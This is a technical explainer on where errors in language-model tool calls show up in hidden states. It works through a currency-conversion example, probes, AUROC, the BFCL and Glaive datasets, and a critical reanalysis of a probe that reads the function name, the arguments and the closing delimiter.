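# Where a tool call shows its errors: hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the closing delimiter

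## Tool calls, hidden states and probes

A tool call is structured text in which a language model names a function and supplies its arguments. A model on its own can only write text, but tool calls let it look up a flight, send an email or place a stock order. The program around the model detects the call, runs the function and passes the result back. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability essential for agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task by using tools. Mistakes are more serious here than in ordinary prose because software acts on them. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stock order where one wrong word, "Sell" instead of "Buy", carries out the opposite of what the user asked.

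While a model writes a tool call, it computes a long vector of numbers for every piece of text. Researchers have trained small classifiers on these vectors to predict whether the call is wrong before it runs. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the last-layer vectors at the start of the function name, at the arguments and at the closing bracket.

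### One call, token by token

Suppose a user asks how much 250 euros is in US dollars, and the model has a function named `convert_currency` in its list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description that gives the function's name and purpose, its arguments, the type of each argument and which of them a call must include. This schema requires a number, `amount`, and two strings, `from_currency` and `to_currency`. The argument names follow a currency tool in Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their tool list also holds two near neighbours: `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, which returns the current exchange rate, and `currency_conversion.get_rate`, which returns the rate on a given date. The correct call is:

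`convert_currency(amount=250, from_currency="EUR", to_currency="USD")`

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, while a compound such as a function name tends to split into several sub-tokens. Every model family has its own vocabulary and splits text differently, so the split below is only one plausible example.

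| Position | Tokens | Part of the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `convert` | function-name position (first sub-token of the name) |
| 2 | `_currency` | rest of the name |
| 3 | `(` | opening bracket |
| 4–17 | `amount` `=` `250` `,` `from` `_currency` `="` `EUR` `",` `to` `_currency` `="` `USD` `"` | argument span |
| 18 | `)` | closing delimiter |

Some models write their calls as JSON, a data format built from nested braces, so the closing delimiter is a brace. Some vocabularies also have a single token for a quotation mark followed by a bracket. The last argument and the closing delimiter then share a token, and a researcher has to decide whether to count it with the argument or the delimiter.

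### Hidden states and the next token

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first looks up a vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each update them. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The 18 tokens of the currency call therefore produce 18 × 32 = 576 hidden states, and anyone who wants to detect errors must select from them or combine them.

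In each layer, an attention step computes a weighted sum of information from different positions, and a second step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention in these models is causal, which means that the sum for a position includes only that position and earlier ones. If h(t, ℓ) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, counting positions from the start of the prompt, then h(t, ℓ) depends only on h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1). The state at `250` can therefore carry information about the user's question, the schemas and the function name, which all precede it, but it cannot depend on the model having written `EUR`, which comes later.

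Because causal attention prevents later tokens from altering earlier states, a researcher can feed a finished call back through the model and recover the states the model had while writing it, apart from rounding differences. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) collected their states this way in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, because the fast software that generated their calls exposed only the last layer.

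That last layer has a special job. After a rescaling, the model multiplies the final-layer state by a matrix with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. The result is one score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores s into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

If the scores at position 10, the `="` after `from_currency`, were 9 for `EUR`, 7 for `USD`, 5 for `GBP` and far lower for everything else, the probabilities of those three tokens would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The model would write `EUR` if the software always took the most likely token, but would sometimes write `USD` if the software sampled from these probabilities.

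The final-layer state at a position gives the scores for the next token. So the model uses the state at position 10 to choose `EUR`, and the state at position 11, where `EUR` sits, gives the scores for the punctuation that follows. Likewise, the model chose `convert` using the state at the token before it, not the state at `convert`.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. Yeats and colleagues use logistic regression, the simplest common kind. With z for the hidden state and y = 1 for a wrong call, the probe computes

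p(y = 1 | z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. The product w·z multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then converts the sum of w·z and b into an error score between 0 and 1. If hidden states had only two numbers, with z = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8 and the error score about 0.69. For Llama-3.1-8B such a probe has 4,097 parameters, compared with about eight billion in the model. Training adjusts w and b until wrong calls in a training set tend to score high and correct ones low, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The researchers then test the probe on calls not used in training.

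Healy and colleagues replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network, which lets the classifier respond to combinations of numbers. A researcher can also build the input z from several hidden states instead of one, by averaging them or joining them end to end.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a plain meaning: the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Take six invented calls. The two wrong ones score 0.81 and 0.40, and the four correct ones score 0.55, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a wrong call and a correct one. The wrong call at 0.81 beats all four correct calls. The one at 0.40 beats three and loses to 0.55. Seven of eight pairs come out in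 the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. (A tie would count as half.)

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe's accuracy on the same six calls is four out of six. It flags the calls scored 0.81 and 0.55, which catches one wrong call, misses the other and raises one false alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm is equally accurate, because most of the calls are correct. AUROC avoids this problem and needs no threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get at a particular threshold.

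### Ways for a call to be wrong

Researchers often call wrong tool calls hallucinations, but they define the term differently. Qi and colleagues separate tool-selection hallucination (a nonexistent or irrelevant tool) from tool-usage hallucination (invalid arguments). In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for calls that assume something false about the environment, such as a file that does not exist. In the broad sense, the term covers any call that is wrong for the request, well formed or not, and any needed call that the model left out. Healy and colleagues distinguish five types of error, and Yeats and colleagues distinguish six. The lists overlap, and merging them gives the following types.

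| Error | Example for the currency request | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed text | the closing bracket is missing | yes |
| Invented function | `exchange_money(...)`, which is not in the tool list | yes |
| Invented argument name | `source="EUR"` | yes |
| Missing argument | no `to_currency` | yes |
| Wrong type | `amount="two hundred and fifty"` | yes |
| Plausible wrong value | `amount=2500`, or the two currencies swapped | no |
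| Unsuitable tool | `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate(...)`, which returns a rate and converts nothing | no |
| Unneeded call | a conversion when the user only asked which countries use the euro | no |
| Needed call left out | the model guesses a dollar figure in prose | no, as there is no call to check |

A schema check is ordinary code that parses the call, looks up the function name in the tool list and compares the arguments with the schema. Constrained decoding can even prevent some of the errors this check catches, by blocking any token that would break the required format as the model writes. Because simple software can handle these errors, a probe has more to offer on wrong values and unneeded calls, which Yeats and colleagues single out as hard to detect by traditional means.

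A more detailed schema catches more errors. If the schema lists the permitted currency codes, a check will reject `"EURO"` but still accept `"GBP"` from a model that should have written `"EUR"`.

Code can check somewhat more than the schema. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, check in order whether the function is in the list, whether the argument names fit the schema, and whether the user's request supports the values. The third check looks for the values in the request, so `amount=2500` fails when the user wrote 250. But if the user had typed both "EUR" and "USD", a call that swapped them would pass. Shan and colleagues test a call against the live environment, for instance by checking that a file exists before a coding agent opens it. That helps little with a currency conversion, which runs without an error even when the amount is wrong.

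Wrong values are also hard to catch with simple checks because a correct value can reach a call by several routes, as *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. The model may copy the value from the conversation, as with 250, or take it from the result of an earlier tool call. It may change the format, as when "euros" becomes `EUR`. It may fill in a default from the schema, such as today's date in `currency_conversion.get_rate`. Or it may infer the value, such as dollars when a user asks what 250 euros will buy in Boston. A value that appears nowhere in the request may therefore be correct.

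### Two datasets and their labels

To train a probe, researchers need many tool calls, each labeled correct or wrong. Most studies of tool calls take their requests from one or both of two public collections.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) comes from the Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley. Each item pairs a request with one or more function schemas. In the simple categories, the model has one function to call. In the "multiple" category, it must pick the right function from several, and the "parallel" categories ask for more than one call. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists four versions. The second added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, the third added conversations over several turns, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Yeats and colleagues use 750 single-turn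 items, made up of 550 simple ones (400 in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript) and 200 from the "multiple" category.

In one item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the benchmark to another testing framework, the user asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The schema describes a function that takes two integers and a decimal number, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Even here, the model has to convert "60%" to 0.6.

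Glaive Function Calling v2, from Glaive AI, is much larger and less uniform. It contains conversations in which an assistant has functions available, and sometimes the right response is to call none of them. Yeats and colleagues started from about 113,000 prompts and responses. They kept those where the assistant's first response contained exactly one function call with arguments, dropped all later turns, and ended with 35,781 pairs of a prompt and a reference call.

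Labelling works the same way in both collections. The model writes a call from the request and the schemas, without seeing the reference call, and a program compares the two. BFCL's program first parses each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the argument names and values, so that spacing makes no difference. It then compares the parts, including the types of the values. Because no second model acts as judge, *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks. Healy and colleagues use a similar rule for Glaive calls. They label a call wrong if the function name differs from the reference, or if the arguments still differ after the program has put both sides into a standard form.

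"Wrong" in these datasets therefore means "different from the reference". Agarwal and colleagues found that BFCL's comparison rejects several kinds of correct calls, mostly when they applied it to other datasets. It can reject a list whose items are in a different order, a string that differs only in capitalization or punctuation, or a call that omits an argument whose default value was correct. For example, a model can correctly call `currency_conversion.get_rate` for today's rate without giving the date, but if the reference includes the date, the call is labeled an error in the training data.

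The label also applies to the whole call. If the model writes `convert_currency(amount=250, from_currency="EUR", to_currency="GBP")` and only one currency code is wrong, the call still gets y = 1. A probe trained on the state at `convert` gets that label too, although the model wrote `convert` fifteen tokens before the mistake.

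## What each position can and cannot contain

Because attention is causal, the hidden state at `convert` is identical whether the model later writes the correct `to_currency="USD"` or the wrong `to_currency="GBP"`. A probe that reads only this state must give both calls the same error score.

Such a probe can still beat guessing by predicting errors before they occur. Leaving the second currency out of the request makes a wrong value more likely, and the state at `convert` can reflect that omission. If the software samples its tokens, the state cannot contain the outcome of a later random draw. If the software always takes the most likely token, the prompt determines the whole call, but the model still needs fourteen more passes to reach the wrong currency code, and nothing in the architecture puts their result into the state at `convert`.

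### The earliest position for each error

An error begins at the first token that no correct call could have at that point. For the currency request, those tokens are as follows.

| Error | First token that rules out a correct call | Position | First part of the three-position feature to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded call | the token that opens the call | before 1 | function name |
| Invented function, `exchange_money(...)` | `exchange` | 1 | function name |
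| Unsuitable tool, `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate(...)` | `currency` | 1 | function name |
| Wrong type, `amount="two hundred and fifty"` | `="` in place of `=` | 5 | arguments |
| Wrong value, `amount=2500` | `0` after `250` | 7 | arguments |
| Invented argument name, `source="EUR"` | `source` | 8 | arguments |
| Wrong value, currencies swapped | `USD` after `from_currency="` | 11 | arguments |
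| Missing argument, no `to_currency` | `)` after `from_currency="EUR"` | 13 | closing delimiter |
| Malformed text, no closing bracket | whatever the model writes in its place | 18 | none, as there is no delimiter |
| Needed call left out | the prose answer | no call | none |

Some of these entries depend on the vocabulary and the tool list. The row for `amount=2500` applies to a vocabulary that splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. If 2500 were a single token, the error would first appear at position 6. An invented function called `convert_money` would look right at its first sub-token and wrong only at its second. Healy and colleagues count a bypassed tool among their five error types, but an answer without a call has none of their three positions, so the three-position feature does not exist in the last row.

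The table gives the earliest position at which an error could be visible. A state there contains the error only if the model also computes that something is wrong, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Suppose the model gives `USD` a probability of 0.12 after `from_currency="`, and the software samples it. The model's computation favoured `EUR`, so later states may well reflect the conflict. But if the model misread the request and gave `USD` a probability of 0.97, its later states may look just like those of a correct call, because the model's input doesn't include the reference call that makes this one wrong.

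### The function name

The state that selects `convert` is at position 0, one token before the name. This is either the end of the prompt or the token that opens the call. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) read tool choice from this position in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. In their synthetic tests, the prompt already contains the start of the answer, so the model writes a tool name next. For each tool, they average the states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They then predict which tool a new request needs by finding the average vector closest to the new request's state.

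The function-name position comes just after this choice, and some information is lost in between. Suppose position 0 gave `convert` a probability of 0.55 and `currency` 0.40, so that the right tool only narrowly beat the ones that return rates. The next pass through the model receives the token `convert` but not these probabilities, and it can't look them up. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention in each layer reads the states that the layer below produced at the current and earlier positions. No later position therefore reads a final-layer state. The model could recompute from the lower layers at position 0 that the choice was close, but it may not. A researcher who wants the margin of the choice should read position 0 directly.

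The state at `convert` instead contains the result of the choice, which the model can compare with the request and the tool descriptions. It does not contain the arguments. In the final layer, the model uses this state to predict `_currency`, and if only one tool in the list begins with `convert`, that token is almost fully determined.

When several tools share a first sub-token, the model chooses between them at the function-name position rather than at position 0. One of Wu and colleagues' tool lists, for example, contains `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. For all four, the final layer at position 0 only has to produce `get`. The final-layer state at `get` then scores the sub-tokens that distinguish the tools, so a wrong choice first appears in the text at the second sub-token. This is also why a last-layer edit at the last prompt token never switched a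 call from one `get_` tool to another.

The two rate tools in the currency list share a longer prefix. If the vocabulary splits their names into `currency`, `_conversion`, `.get`, `_latest`, `_rate` and `currency`, `_conversion`, `.get`, `_rate`, the model chooses between them at the third sub-token, `.get`, and a mistake first shows at the fourth, `_latest` or `_rate`. The state at `currency` comes two tokens before the choice.

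The names of real tools often start with the same token. Wu and colleagues use a list from ToolBench, a benchmark of real web services, with three tools from each of five domains, and all three tool names in a domain start with the same token. A probe that reads the first sub-token across many tool lists therefore gets hidden states from before, during and after the choice of tool, and nothing marks which is which.

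### The argument span

When the model gets a value, a type or an argument name wrong, the wrong tokens themselves lie in the argument span. The difficulty is the averaging. Take a span of twenty tokens, two of them wrong, and suppose that some direction in the hidden states responds to errors. Along it, the probe's sum w·z averages 0 at correct tokens and 3 at wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Averaged over the span, a correct call scores 0 and a wrong call scores

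(2 × 3 + 18 × 0) / 20 = 0.3

Averaging over 20 tokens shrinks the error signal to a tenth of its size. How much harder this makes the error to detect depends on the noise. Averaging also shrinks noise that is independent at each token, to 1/√20 (about 0.22) of its size, but it does not reduce noise common to the whole call, such as noise from the topic of the request. If the scores of correct and incorrect calls are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC follows from the gap between their means divided by the noise.

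| What the probe reads | Gap between wrong and correct calls | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong token | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average, with the error only at the two wrong tokens | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Average, with ten later tokens carrying a third of the error | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Real calls probably fall between the two columns on the right, because every state in a call depends on the same prompt and function name.

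The last row shows how attention could undo the dilution. Later tokens can attend to the wrong ones, and if ten of them each show a shift of 1, the average rises to (2 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 20 = 0.8. With independent noise, the error would then be easier to detect from the average than from a single wrong token. The architecture allows this spreading but does not require it, and spreading can't help much with an error near the end. A wrong code for `to_currency` at position 16 has only a quotation mark after it in the span, so a probe on the average may well detect the same kind of mistake more easily in the first argument than in the last.

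Swapped currencies are a special case because the right call and the swapped one contain exactly the same tokens in a different order. In models such as Llama, which add no position information to the token vectors, the two averages are identical before the first layer. Any difference in later layers must come from what attention has mixed into the states.

Averaging over the span also dilutes signs of uncertainty. Of the span's fourteen final-layer states, three involve a real choice: those that select `250`, `EUR` and `USD`. Most of the other eleven select punctuation or the rest of an argument name, which the schema fixes. If the model was uncertain about one currency code, only one of the fourteen states shows it directly.

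### The closing delimiter

Of the three positions, only the closing delimiter comes after the complete call. Its state can depend on every token of the name and the arguments, and attention can set the currency codes against the user's words. It is also the first place where a missing argument is certain. (In the currency call, a plain `"` after `EUR`, where the correct call has `",`, would already be a strong hint.)

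After the closing bracket of a single call, the next token is almost always the marker that ends the call or the turn. BFCL's parallel categories are an exception, since another call may follow. Otherwise, correct and wrong calls lead to the same next token, so whatever distinguishes them in the final-layer state must have little effect on the prediction of that token.

There is plenty of room for such differences. Suppose the end marker has a score of 15 and its only serious rival a score of 5. If an error in the call narrowed this gap by a whole point, the probability of the end marker would drop from 0.99995 to 0.99988. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the general rule for small changes Δs in the scores:

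change in prediction ≈ ½ Σ pᵢ pⱼ (Δsᵢ − Δsⱼ)², summed over all pairs of tokens i, j

The change in prediction here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each pair of tokens is weighted by the product of their probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, every product is close to zero, so the state can vary considerably with little change in the prediction.

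The final-layer state at `)` has room for information about errors, but training rewards it only for predicting the next token, and that prediction is almost perfect whether the call is right or wrong. Information stored at the bracket could still be useful later in the conversation. When the model writes an answer or another call after the tool returns its result, attention can read the bracket's states from every layer except the last. A model might therefore collect a summary of the call there, which researchers can test by patching states at punctuation. But that summary may describe the call without indicating whether it was right. Later tokens would also use the summary only from layers below the last, so any trace of it in the final layer would be incidental.

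### The final layer

In Llama and Qwen models, the step from the final-layer state h to the scores s is

s = W · norm(h), where norm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

The normalisation divides h by the root mean square of its numbers, with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero, and then multiplies each number by a learned weight in γ. W is the output matrix, which for Llama-3-8B has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns.

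The model uses a final-layer state only to compute this product. The layers above a middle-layer state build on it at the same position, and attention at later positions reads it. It follows from the architecture that training shapes the final-layer state at `250` only to predict the comma that follows, but shapes the middle-layer states there for everything the model writes afterwards, including its eventual answer to the user.

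The final layer may still hold information about more than the next token. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so earlier information stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Liang and colleagues note that researchers usually assume the output matrix keeps different normalised states distinct. If so, converting the state to probabilities discards only the state's length and any constant that all the scores share. (LayerNorm, the normalisation in older models such as GPT-2, also removes the mean.) A more likely problem is that differences about the next token dominate the final-layer states, in which case a small probe trained on a few thousand calls may struggle to pick out a fainter difference about correctness.

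Experiments on other tasks are consistent with this. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time, only for the tokens before a chosen point, and measured how much the computation changed at the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed the computation at those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, although the second-half layers strongly affected the predictions at the tokens where they were skipped. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the current token.

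*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared all layers of several models on 32 tasks in which a program classifies, groups or ranks texts using the models' hidden states. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the final one, with average gains of 2 to 16 percent. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that middle layers encode facts and numbers well, but applying the output matrix yields the matching words only at later layers.

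None of this concerns errors in tool calls. A state does well at text classification if it captures topic and meaning, so a layer could be excellent at that without reflecting a swapped currency code. Healy and colleagues hypothesize that the final layer contains enough information to tell correct calls from wrong ones. The architecture allows this but gives no reason to expect the final layer to be the best place to look. On these grounds alone, a researcher with access to every layer would start with the middle layers.

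### Neurons that regulate confidence

One known mechanism puts something like self-doubt into the final layer without changing which token scores highest. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines the entropy neurons behind it. A neuron here is one unit in the second step of a layer. It adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by how strongly the unit responds. Entropy neurons add long vectors in directions that the output matrix shrinks almost to nothing, so these vectors have little direct effect on the scores. But they make the state longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

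The scores of 9, 7 and 5 for `EUR`, `USD` and `GBP` give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron lengthens the state by half, the scores fall to 6, 4.7 and 3.3, and the probabilities become 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. `EUR` still leads, but by a smaller margin. If the added vector is at right angles to the original state, it has to be about 1.12 times as long as that state to lengthen it this much (√(1 + 1.12²) ≈ 1.5).

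Stolfo and colleagues tested this account on GPT-2 Small by fixing a neuron's response at its average value, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in other models, up to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but reducing the penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

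Later work supports the mechanism but complicates its possible use in error detection. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, they counted 96 of the 4,096 dimensions as having almost no direct effect on the scores. They then gave the models false statements to continue, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and switched the neurons off. In most of the models, some answers shifted towards copying the false statement. This may be relevant to tool calls, where the model copies many values from the request, but the source of the answer changed in at most 1 percent of prompts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some features in these low-effect directions strongly alter the spread of the output probabilities, while others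 have almost no effect.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both and had very similar properties, so they cannot explain the difference in confidence between the two. Models that call tools have usually been post-trained, and any effect this has on their confidence must come from some other mechanism.

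In ten models, Xu took the 5 percent of directions that the output matrix amplifies least and replaced each state's component there with an average. The scores moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predictions changed several times as much on average, even with the divisor held fixed. This happens because the leading candidates for the next token differ from each other along these directions. The effect varied a lot between documents, and the total change in prediction exceeded the random one in only 47 to 68 percent of them, depending on the model. These directions can still affect the output, for example by helping to settle the choice when the model has to choose between `EUR` and `USD`.

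A probe on the final layer could pick up the work of entropy neurons, because normalisation removes the length of the state but keeps the share of it that lies in the low-effect directions. Because of the off-by-one shift, these neurons would regulate the model's confidence in the token it is about to write. At `="`, that token is the currency code, so the signal would be close to what an error detector needs. At `)`, it is the end marker. Stolfo and colleagues' mechanism shows that a final-layer state can hold information with little effect on which token comes next, but it gives no reason to think that the information at the closing delimiter is about whether the call was right.

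## The first probe on function name, arguments and closing delimiter

Healy and colleagues, four researchers at Amazon, published the three-position feature on 8 January 2026. Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model*, credit it as the first demonstration that a probe can detect wrong tool calls from the hidden states of a single run of the model. (Three of these four authors also worked on the original.)

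The method adapts earlier work on prose. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network on the hidden state at the last word of a statement to predict whether the statement was true. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, trained without human labels. They cut off Wikipedia articles just before a name, let the model continue, and checked whether the model produced the right name.

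Su and colleagues also compared several positions and layers. They trained classifiers on 5,000 continuations written by Llama 2 13B Chat and tested them on another 5,000. The final-layer state at the last token gave 71.2 percent accuracy, the final-layer average over all tokens gave 69.9 percent, and the average of those two vectors gave 71.9 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could explain the order of the top two. They tried the first layer, the last layer and averages over several layers, but no middle layer by itself, so their results don't show whether the final layer, which Healy and colleagues also prefer, works better than a middle one.

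Healy and colleagues train a separate classifier for each model, and another test by Su and colleagues supports this choice. When they trained the classifier for Llama 2 7B Chat on text written by another model, OPT, the correlation between its scores and human judgments of sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

### How the detector works

Healy and colleagues took their requests from Glaive, in five areas that require arithmetic: quick calculations, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. They built one agent for each area and sent each agent only the requests that matched its tools.

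Healy and colleagues get their labels with a version of the Wikipedia trick. They remove the reference call from the conversation, have the model write the call itself, and save the final-layer states from that run. They then label the model's call by comparing it with the reference, with the arguments of both in a standard form. They call this training unsupervised because no person labels the model's calls, but it still needs a dataset with known correct calls, which an organisation with its own private tools may not have.

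The feature joins three vectors end to end:

z = h(t_func, L) ‖ [h(t₁, L) + … + h(t_k, L)] / k ‖ h(t_end, L)

Here L is the final layer, t_func and t_end are the positions of the function name and the closing delimiter, and t₁ to t_k are the argument tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, z has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 numbers. An optional matrix can shorten z, but it is not used by default.

The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units:

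p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

The matrix W₁ forms 512 weighted sums of the numbers in z. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and w₂ combines the rest into one error score. With 12,288 inputs, W₁ alone has about 6.3 million weights, but the training set, 60 percent of 2,411 calls, has only about 1,450 examples. A network of this size could memorise them. To limit this, Healy and colleagues switch off a random tenth of the units during training and shrink the weights slightly at each step. They also stop training once the loss on a separate validation set, another 20 percent of the calls, has not improved for five passes through the training data.

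They also use the validation set to choose the alarm threshold, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05, and to rescale the scores so that they can be read as probabilities. Of the calls that score 0.7, for example, about 70 percent should be wrong.

The error score is available as soon as the model has written the closing delimiter, but not before, because z includes the state at that token. The software can still block the call before the function runs, ask the user to confirm it, switch to a fallback or have the model try again. The score takes little extra computation, since the model computes the final-layer states anyway.

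Healy and colleagues do not explain how they handled answers that bypass the tool, for which z does not exist. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) faced the same problem in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, which studied agents on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 311 of 4,147 steps, the model left out a call it should have made. They labeled these steps as errors but dropped them from every comparison that needed the tokens of a call. Their own probe reads the last token of the prompt, which exists whether or not the model makes a call.

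### Results for correct and wrong calls

Healy and colleagues tested three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They report the best accuracy, 86.4 percent, in their abstract. The table compares the accuracies with those of a detector that labels every tool call correct.

| Model | Calls | Wrong calls | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Share of wrong calls caught (recall) | Share of alarms that were right (precision) |
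|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,411 | 587 (24%) | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,411 | 1,036 (43%) | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 2,000 | 333 (17%) | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe catches about 310 of the 587 wrong calls and raises some 50 false alarms. That could be useful in practice, though it misses nearly half the errors. For Qwen-7B, it catches about 206 of 333 wrong calls but also flags about 400 correct ones, roughly two false alarms for every error it catches. Its accuracy on Qwen-7B is nine points below that of a detector that never flags a call.

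The Qwen probe does carry some information. Averaging the recall on correct calls and the recall on wrong calls gives both classes equal weight, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The probes score 0.75 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Qwen-7B. The signal is modest in all three models, and they are much closer on this measure than on accuracy. Healy and colleagues set the threshold for balanced performance. With a higher threshold, the Qwen probe would probably have been more accurate but missed more errors.

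According to the abstract, the method also does particularly well on wrong parameters and unsuitable tools. The results pool all types of error, so they don't support this claim. The types of error also affect which positions are useful to probe. In a larger sample of Glaive calls, Yeats and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B made errors in 28 percent of its calls. Arguments of the wrong type accounted for 19 percentage points and plausible wrong values for another 6, so about nine in ten errors were in argument values. If the errors in Healy and colleagues' data were similar, the state at the function name came before almost all of them and could help only by predicting them.

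It is also unclear which calls the results cover. A test set of 20 percent would have about 482 calls, but the counts in the table add up to the whole dataset of 2,411. (For Qwen-7B they add up to 2,000, and Healy and colleagues do not explain the missing 411.) If the figures include the training calls, they overstate how well the probe would do on new ones. This would not be a problem if Healy and colleagues rotated the split, so that each call got its score from a classifier that was not trained on it, or if they computed the percentages on the test set and printed the counts for the full dataset beside them.

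If the same template, with different numbers filled in, appears in both the training and the test set, a classifier can score well by recognising which templates tend to go wrong. Noël and colleagues put each template in only one of the two sets and say that this matches the original protocol, but the original paper gives only the percentages for the split.

### The comparison with repeated sampling

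Healy and colleagues compare the probe with two methods that need no access to hidden states. Both run the same request three times, on the assumption that a model will repeat a correct call but vary a wrong one. The first, non-contradiction probability, checks whether the function names and arguments agree. The second, semantic similarity, turns the calls into vectors and measures the angle between them. Neither can catch an error that the model makes every time, such as always writing `USD` where the user meant Canadian dollars. Both also have higher overhead, which Healy and colleagues put at five times that of a single run, although three samples would suggest three times.

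The paper's comparison table is captioned as showing performance on hallucinations. That seems to be true for the two sampling methods, but the probe's row repeats averages over both classes, weighted by the number of calls in each. The next table gives precision and then recall, with the probe scored both on hallucinations alone and by the weighted average. It omits semantic similarity, whose figures are almost the same as those for agreement.

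| Model | Probe, as printed in the comparison | Probe, on wrong calls only | Agreement of three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.34, 0.62 | 0.99, 0.45 |

Average recall, weighted by class size, equals accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B, it is (1,824 × 0.97 + 587 × 0.53) / 2,411 = 0.86. A detector that never flagged an error would score 0.76 on the same measure.

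Healy and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling methods have higher precision and accuracy, but credit the probe with higher recall on all three models. When recall is measured on wrong calls alone, the probe's is higher only for Qwen-7B, where two thirds of its alarms are false. For GPT-OSS-20B, where they consider the probe's recall especially noteworthy, it catches 53 percent of the errors, while sampling catches 79 percent. The probe's remaining advantage is that it needs only one run.

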